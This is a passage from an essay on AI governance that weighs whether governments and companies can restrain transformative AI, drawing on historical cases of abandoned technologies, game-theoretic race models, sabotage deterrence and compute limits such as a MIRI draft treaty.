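Even people who accept that restraint is possible often think AI is too valuable for anyone to forgo. Amodei puts its value at trillions of dollars a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility that AI raises output by several orders of magnitude, which would make it worth more than everything the world now produces. Gains that large can make even the frontier companies' enormous spending look reasonable. If a company spent $300 billion for a one-in-ten chance of earning $3 trillion a year, its expected earnings in the first year would equal what it spent.

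Katja Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that a machine likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so no one has an economic incentive to build it. Borretti makes the related point that a superintelligent economy might grow explosively and leave humans out. Both arguments depend on pessimism about controlling such systems, which many of the people building them don't share. Grace accepts that decision-makers may be wrong about the danger, or may care more about early success than about later harm. Companies act on the value they expect from AI, so Grace's argument would restrain them only if it persuaded them.

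The argument from value has a different weakness, which doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. A technology's value attracts only those who can capture it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Despite this thousandfold return, opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. But a cooler climate benefits everyone, and whoever pays for it can't charge the others who benefit. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who gains the biggest reason to doubt that its cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture, since companies can charge for access to a model.

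### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects a broader set of delayed or abandoned technologies, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet version of the internet. The cases differ in how much people gave up and how long their restraint lasted.

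In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Local protests grew into a national movement, and regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Americans have started and finished only two reactors since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

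AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the United States gave up by not building more nuclear power. It assumes that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year (0.8 billion × $20). It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Compared with cheap natural gas, however, the direct saving would be marginal, so regulation may not be the only reason companies stopped building. AI Impacts is also unsure whether anyone meant the rules to stop construction, so this may not be a case of deliberate restraint.

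Italy and Germany more clearly chose to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it after the Chernobyl disaster, the country shut all four of its plants by 1990, and 94 per cent of voters in a 2011 referendum rejected a plan to start again. Germany decided on its final phase-out after the 2011 accident at Fukushima and closed its last plants in 2023. A study that AI Impacts cites found that closing the first half of the plants in the German phase-out led each year to $3.4 billion in operating and climate costs and 1,100 deaths, against benefits of $0.2 billion.

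France never restrained nuclear power, and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. China and India are building many more reactors. American restraint is now weakening, partly because of AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology firms are among the main backers of a nuclear revival to power their data centres. A technology can therefore seem to have no political future for forty years and still return once a rich industry wants it.

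After 1945 no government could dismiss the atomic bomb as hype. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today it has about ten. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments ran or considered, and most ended without a bomb. Because the count includes programmes that were only considered, it overstates how many countries gave up a serious project. Still, Sweden and Switzerland were rich and technically able to build a bomb, and both chose not to.

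The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, protection by nuclear-armed allies, diplomatic pressure and cost have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew from it before testing one.

However, the states that held back were mostly followers. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers draw from this is that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The leading powers did accept some limits later, after building thousands of weapons. They agreed to restrict testing, nobody has exploded a larger bomb than the Soviet one of 1961,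 and the weapon that the American physicist Edward Teller planned, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development and stockpiling as well. No country openly has such a programme today. States gave up a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, though one that is hard to aim and might infect the attacker's own people. Nuclear powers also had another deterrent, so they lost relatively little by giving it up.

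The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention had no inspection system, and a superpower was able to violate it for about two decades. This is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty, because secretly developing AI might give a country a far more useful advantage than secretly developing biological weapons. It is also a reason for caution about the historical record, since a ban can look successful for years while someone is breaking it.

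**Human cloning and heritable gene editing.** No scientist has reproduced a human by cloning, although Lovely notes in The Guardian that it has been technically possible for over a decade. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. National laws and professional norms have otherwise held. Grace finds it notable that countries abstain without any explicit agreement, even though genetic enhancement could make them more competitive.

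Embryo editing offers governments little immediate advantage. A government that edited embryos today would wait twenty years for the first adults, and nobody yet knows how to produce large improvements in complex traits such as intelligence. The case is good evidence that scientists in rival countries can share a taboo, but poor evidence that governments would give up a large and immediate advantage.

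Biologists handled recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in a way closer to the staged regime that Carlsmith favours for AI. They paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next year. Nautilus' *Will humans be able to control computers that are smarter than us* reports that they agreed there to resume risky experiments only behind airlocks, with microbes weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. The pause was short, but some of the rules survive in national guidelines.

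Mirror organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria. Following this advice would mean giving up a scientific goal and a possible way to manufacture long-lasting drugs, though the scientists did not oppose work on mirror molecules themselves. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away, so this restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

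### What made restraint hold

Strong social norms mattered in most of these cases, especially where regulators could enforce them. AI Impacts suggests that a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would lose its standing in medicine, and perhaps its business. Scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has a vast literature and many people with careers in it, so an informal taboo like the one against mirror life would come very late.

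Restraint is also easier when the people who make safety decisions don't profit from the technology. Nuclear regulators are blamed for approving a dangerous reactor but rarely for blocking a safe one. AI companies mostly make their own safety decisions and collect the revenue. Governments could give those decisions to regulators, but the regulators would need to recognise what they were regulating. A nuclear plant under construction is easy to identify, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

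Maas finds that countries and companies gave up more readily on projects that would take a long time, might never pay off, and had no profitable uses along the way. A single institution often controlled the project, so one decision could end it. AI fits this pattern poorly, because companies sell each improvement and use the revenue to help fund the next. Hundreds of millions of people now use their products. The US defence research agency DARPA had no such business to close when it cut its programme for "machines that think" in the early 1990s, and it could redirect the money.

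AI shares some features that have helped restrain other technologies. Many people fear it, and fear of nuclear power led to votes and laws against that technology after accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima. The most advanced AI development is concentrated in a few companies and depends on expensive chips that only a few suppliers can make. AI Impacts argues that when regulation stifles a center of innovation, the work usually doesn't just move elsewhere, because few places have the necessary talent, money and institutions. But people can do AI research remotely, and they can copy a finished model as easily as any other file.

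These features may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is rising fast, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across scattered machines. Nobody knows in advance how far the chips and methods could spread before governments lost that ability.

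Technologies also differ in how much failure of restraint the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants pose roughly twice the risk of one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, a ban as successful as the one on biological weapons would not be enough. This matters less if the goal is to gain time for safety research, since a ban can delay development even if someone eventually breaks it.

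### Selected cases and larger prizes

Critics can object that Grace, Maas and AI Impacts found restraint because they were looking for it. AI Impacts does select this way, since its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* exists to collect cases in which someone passed up substantial value because of harm to others. By October 2023 the project had investigated three cases, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, listed eleven more as plausible but uninvestigated. Maas had about 160 candidates and acknowledged that many needed much more analysis. Some look doubtful. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, but limited battery range is at least as good an explanation.

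A few genuine exceptions, such as Italy's rejection of nuclear power, are enough to refute the claim that people always build what is possible and valuable, however those exceptions were found. But nobody can use these lists to estimate the chance that governments will restrain AI, because they leave out the valuable technologies that people developed without hesitation. AI Impacts concedes that most technologies face no ban or crippling regulation. It thinks frightening technologies, which are the more relevant comparison for AI, often do face one or the other, but it has not counted how often.

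Maas also suspects a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent more readily than the designs that were abandoned. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both effects probably exist, but nobody has measured them, so we can't assume they offset the selection problem.

The record is also short. AI Impacts reports that most of its evidence for global pauses concerns periods of about 50 years, with much less for anything like a thousand. Pauses of 50 years are compatible with the completion conjecture. But Grace complains that people often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. A delay of 50 years would be enough to change most arguments about AI policy.

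The harder objection is that none of these technologies offered economic gains as large as AI might. *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes that very few technologies in history could raise output tenfold, and suggests that those of the Industrial Revolution come closest. England banned the export of its machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. The paper concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but that there is no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

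England's experience is good evidence that a country will struggle to keep a hugely profitable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about whether countries can agree not to use one, because England was using the machines and growing rich, which gave every other country a reason to copy them. No group of countries ever tried to do without the steam engine. Whether such an agreement could hold therefore remains an open question, but the lack of an example is a reason to be cautious about predicting that it would.

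AI Impacts replies that governments know only that someone is promising benefits from AI, as enthusiasts once promised a nuclear-powered future. That reply was stronger when AI companies earned little. Their revenue makes the promise more credible every year, although it is far from proof that AI will multiply the world's output.

Nuclear weapons remain the closest precedent for the military advantage that transformative AI could offer. Many governments that could have built them chose not to, so the weapons spread less widely than Kennedy feared. But many of those governments could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and the two strongest rivals built the weapons as fast as they could.

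## Whether competition forces everyone to build it

The strongest argument for inevitability is that competition forces companies and countries to build transformative AI even if none of them wants it. A company that holds back loses customers and investors to one that carries on, and a country that holds back may become vulnerable to a better-armed rival. Each keeps going because the others might not stop. If this is right, convincing them that AI is dangerous would change very little, because they would still fear falling behind more.

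### Selection by competition

Weak determinism relies on a process much like natural selection, in which only countries that adopt a technology survive. When countries refuse a technology that brings wealth or military power, stronger neighbours conquer some of them and frighten others into adopting it.

Competition forces everyone to build a technology only if it gives a large advantage and rivals are close enough and hostile enough to exploit that advantage. For two centuries after the 1630s, Japan had no serious foreign enemy, and its rulers chose to keep most foreigners out while the country's weapons fell behind Europe's. That isolation lasted until a stronger power, the United States, sent warships in 1853 to end it. Within a few decades, Japan had railways and a modern navy.

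The argument is also stronger for countries than for companies, because a government can suspend competition between its companies, but no higher authority can suspend it between countries.

Experts disagree about how large an advantage AI would give. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, making the rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to copy any lead quickly. If the sceptics are right, the country that finishes second is worse off but safe, so it has much less reason to cut corners.

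Even a large competitive advantage would not show that adopting AI is wise. Competition favors whatever gives an advantage in the short term, and a technology can do that and still ruin everyone who adopts it.

Restraint might also favour reckless developers. Grace summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that campaigns to slow AI mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones build transformative AI first. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes presumably had far less compute than a frontier company, though.

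The comparison with natural selection fits a world of many competitors, none of which can affect what the rest do. Frontier AI has few competitors, and the argument about countries usually concerns only the United States and China. Each can watch the other and respond, so its best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory studies this kind of choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

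In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a shorter sentence by confessing. Both therefore confess, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. If AI is like this, each country does better by rushing whether or not its rival does, but if both rush, both end up worse off than if neither had.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race in these terms. It measures a country's security as

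U = m − ψ × m′

where m is the country's own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for the intensity of the rivalry. If a country pauses while its rival continues, m′ grows, m doesn't, and the country becomes less secure. The paper concludes that both sides will cut safety work to the minimum.

But the formula has no term for catastrophe. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a future one. Some officials may well think that way, but a model that leaves out the main reason for pausing will favour racing. The formula also doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. When the two countries are equal, each has security of (1 − ψ) × m. If ψ is below 1, this rises as both race, so neither country has a reason to want a joint pause.

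In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag should join in, since half a stag is worth more than a hare. A hunter who expects the other to chase a hare should chase one too. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. The hunters can reach the better outcome without outside enforcement, but only if each trusts the other to go for the stag.

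### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith argues that AI may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that rushes can destroy itself along with everyone else. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading.

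Carlsmith does not put numbers on how good each outcome would be. Suppose that extinction scores 0, a world led by your country scores 1, one led by the rival scores 0.2, and a shared order scores 0.6. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
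| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 + half of 0.08 = 0.29 |

You do better by holding back if the rival holds back (0.54 versus 0.50), and by rushing if the rival rushes (0.29 versus 0.08). If the rival sees its own choices the same way, both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes. That requires the rival to believe that its own AI would be the safer one. Both countries can easily believe this about their own AI, even though they can't both be right.

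The result depends on m, the score for a shared order. When the rival holds back, doing the same is better only if 0.9m is greater than 0.5, so m must exceed about 0.56. If m were 0.5, a joint halt would score 0.45, and rushing would be better whatever the rival did. Both countries would still prefer a joint halt to a race, which scores 0.29, so this small change would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

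Even in the stag hunt, with the scores in the table, holding back is the better choice only if you think the rival is at least 84 per cent likely to hold back as well, because you lose far more by being wrong than you gain by being right. If a shared order scored 0.8, the threshold would fall to about 49 per cent. Making a rival's restraint easier to check therefore helps, as does making the shared outcome more attractive. Carlsmith adds that if each side assumes the other will rush, both will.

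### Beliefs and values that change the result

A government that thinks the chance of extinction is zero in every case will rush. If its rival holds back, it scores 1 by rushing and 0.6 by holding back too. If both rush, it also scores 0.6 on average, so it gains nothing from a treaty to halt and loses whatever benefits would have come sooner. Carlsmith points out that such a player fits neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't want everyone to slow down.

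A moderate estimate of the danger can also leave a government with reason to rush. Suppose it puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent if it rushes and 2 per cent if nobody does. It should then hold back only if 0.98m is greater than 0.9, which means that m, its score for a shared order, must be at least about 0.92. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A person with that view who mainly wants humanity to survive may well score a shared order at 0.95 and favour holding back, but a government that cares a great deal about who leads the world probably won't.

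Some governments might regard a rival's victory as no better than extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If the rival's order scores 0 and a shared order is worth the average of the rival's order and the government's own, m is 0.5, and rushing is better whatever the rival does.

Other beliefs make restraint easier. The table assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If both countries built one, and each could independently cause extinction, the chance of surviving a race would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Holding back would then be better even against a rival that rushed, if you scored the rival's order above about 0.33. Carlsmith mentions this case, in which mutual restraint is the only stable outcome.

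If every government saw superintelligence as worthless to its makers, none would need a treaty to avoid building it. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids because almost nobody would benefit from it. Until governments share that view of AI, advocates of restraint can also try to change what governments gain by rushing.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before self-interested countries would choose to pause. In their model two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it paused, there is none. The choice depends on four variables:

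- **The capability gap** is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, compares the harm of a catastrophe with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, describes how unsure the countries are about what superintelligence requires. With low uncertainty, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

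If two rival countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Under the model's formulas, this gain is worth the added danger if C is below about 1.6, so both countries race. If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races. Between those values, both countries racing and both pausing are each stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt.

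These values of C are measured from the loser's position, so a country may not reach them even if it thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as victory is good, as most people surely would. On the scale in Carlsmith's example, where extinction scores 0 and winning scores 1, a C of 1.6 corresponds to a score of about 0.61 for the rival's victory. A country that scores the rival's victory at 0.2 would race in this model. To hold back, governments therefore have to fear extinction and also find defeat fairly tolerable.

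A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 0.8, down from 1.6. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect because racing improves the odds by less. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, evenly matched rivals can sustain a joint pause once C exceeds about 0.8, and each pauses regardless of what the other does once C exceeds about 2.2.

A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause but tempts the laggard to race. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both moved at the same speed. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses whenever its rival does, whatever the value of C, and it pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. But racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so the laggard joins the pause only if C is above about 3.6. When C is 2, the leader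 pauses and the laggard races. This weakens the hope that a country with a comfortable lead can make the world safe by slowing down.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but they think it is growing because more people now take loss of control seriously. As evidence they cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. These show that concern has spread, but they don't measure how the American or Chinese government weighs extinction against defeat. The paper also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which amounts to setting W at 1.

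The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely, which favors restraint. It also treats each country as a single player making a single choice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that people in real governments have other goals, such as winning the next election, and they expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more countries.

### Races that last for years

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a sufficiently terrible catastrophe always makes countries pause. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of catastrophe may not deter them at all. In simplified form, let V be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe that hits everyone, and p its probability. A country that deploys AGI first can expect (1 − p)V − pD. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it wins nothing and still faces the same risk of catastrophe,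 so it can expect −pD. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, however large D is.

Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy even though they expect a net loss the "suicide region". A higher D makes this region larger, because more deployments carry an expected net loss while the incentive to go first stays the same. For the same reason, Tan expects that even a serious AI accident short of extinction would not stop the race.

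The cancellation works only if the rival will deploy regardless of what you do. If the rival would wait too, and the chance of catastrophe would then fall from p to q, waiting avoids an expected loss of (p − q)D, which grows without limit as D grows. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), using a RAND model, found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

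Countries in an AI race can slow down and see whether their rivals do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race between two firms. Each firm can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. Each firm cares only about its own profits, which a disaster would end permanently.

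Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only "pacing" is stable when it is high. When neither of two firms is ahead, pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. At intermediate risk, either can be stable. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless has little reason to pause, because the risk remains and the firm loses ground. But if both are pacing, a firm that speeds up gains little, because its rival sees this and speeds up too.

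Suppose the two firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms slowed to match it. Both firms would then prefer pacing together to racing together if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. This threshold rises with profit growth, and the leading AI companies' revenue has recently grown about fourfold a year. It would be lower for firms that cared about the harm to everyone else.

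Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. This worry is realistic because AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. But disclosure and inspection can shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden, so how hard it is to escape a race depends partly on policy.

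Tan instead proposes changing the payoffs, either by making a developer liable for up to twice the cost of the catastrophe or by making the winner share the prize. Tan admits that no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but argues that the threat of liability might still deter deployment. That seems unlikely to work on a developer who isn't deterred by the catastrophe itself. Sharing the prize seems more promising, because whoever comes second would lose less.

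### Whether China is racing

In most versions of the argument, China is the competitor that won't stop. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are not convinced that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it means to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted the story of a race almost entirely on their own. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in a policy of racing.

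Rendall and colleagues see signs that even the United States is not consistently racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, yet the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence does point to Chinese interest in superintelligence. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements are weak evidence either way, since a government with a secret programme would have good reason to sound relaxed, as the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

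Beijing's intentions also matter less to companies than to governments. An American company that slows down could lose business to a Chinese competitor even if that competitor isn't trying to build superintelligence. So companies in the two countries can compete without their governments being in a race. Commercial competition should be easier to restrain, because each government can regulate its own companies and neither has yet made its security depend on winning.

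Critics of a halt reply that it would help China whether or not China is racing now. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued after the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, since China would catch up even without racing, but a much weaker one to a halt that binds both countries.

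Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a joint halt could shrink democracies' lead, for example by giving authoritarian countries more time to catch up. He complains that people worried about AI safety are often unwilling to admit this. If an authoritarian state might use AI to dominate the world permanently, losing the lead could be very harmful, although an agreement could in principle hold every country at its current level.

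Rendall and colleagues warn that racing has its own dangers for the United States. It might lose, fear of a sudden shift in power might lead to war, and either country might lose control of its AI. They also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. They object that his plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that American leaders would then choose to slow down. If China isn't racing now, an American sprint is one of the most likely ways to make it start.

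### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without agreeing to anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to physical strikes on data centres.

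In theory, the threat of sabotage can restrain even a government that thinks AI is safe. In the earlier example, such a government scored 1 for rushing and 0.6 for holding back. If successful sabotage would leave it with only 0.2, holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage is above 50 per cent. Treaties and arguments about safety would do much less to restrain this kind of government. Carlsmith also considers it a serious advantage that such deterrence could emerge from existing rivalries, without a new international authority.

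But he thinks the arrangement looks "dangerously unstable", partly because it fails if countries learn to protect their projects. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate after an attack, but a threat of sabotage works only if the attacker can detect the other side's project and sabotage it before it produces a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that rivals may disagree about who is ahead. A government that is unsure how long it has left may decide to strike early.

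The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work in a data centre. They accept that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, deterrence would be weakest while a project still looked harmless, and would become credible only when little time was left to negotiate.

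Sabotage might work better as a way to back up an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement broke down. This would reduce the uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed. However, a country would be unlikely to expose its most valuable computers unless its rival did the same, so the two countries would first need to trust each other enough to make the agreement.

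## How long limits on computing power can hold AI back

Most proposals for restraining AI limit compute, because governments can track chips far more easily than ideas. But as AI methods improve, a fixed limit on compute holds AI back less each year.

### Why compute can be limited

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips. For now,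 though, a few governments working together could still keep track of most new AI chips.

The data centres are also easy to notice. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip they use as a unit of computing power) is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Small clusters are much harder to find.

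It is far easier to limit the training of a model than its use, because training takes many more chips. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government trying to stop a dangerous model from being built can concentrate on large data centres. If it waits until the model exists, it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

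### How better methods wear down a limit

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run larger than some fixed amount of compute, and algorithmic progress makes each unit of compute g times as effective every year. After t years, the largest permitted run is gᵗ times as effective as it was at the start. Over five years, that is a 243-fold increase if g is 3, but only about a 3.7-fold increase if g is 1.3.

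*The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60 times a year, and a rate of 3 is at the low end. At 60 times a year, the permitted run would become 243 times as valuable in about sixteen months. The rate of 1.3 only illustrates what strict limits on research might achieve, since nobody has tried them.

Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 a year, that project would need nearly nine years.

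Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI capabilities and they would have less compute for experiments. But AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up again.

Some proposals therefore restrict research as well as compute. Limits on research are much harder to verify, because a research group needs far less visible equipment than a chip factory. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce these limits fairly well at home, but would struggle to confirm that a rival was doing the same. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research, governments would need a degree of surveillance that he finds "extremely scary".

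Without that confidence, the countries could keep racing on algorithms alone. Each might keep its promises about chips while secretly looking for better methods, assuming the other was doing the same. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if the limits became stricter over time. That delay would be useful because he expects the early years to be the most valuable for safety research.

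### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions by its technical staff. The main limits are:

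| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

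Many existing models took more computing power to train than the ban would allow for new ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴. People could keep using these existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make each permitted run more powerful.

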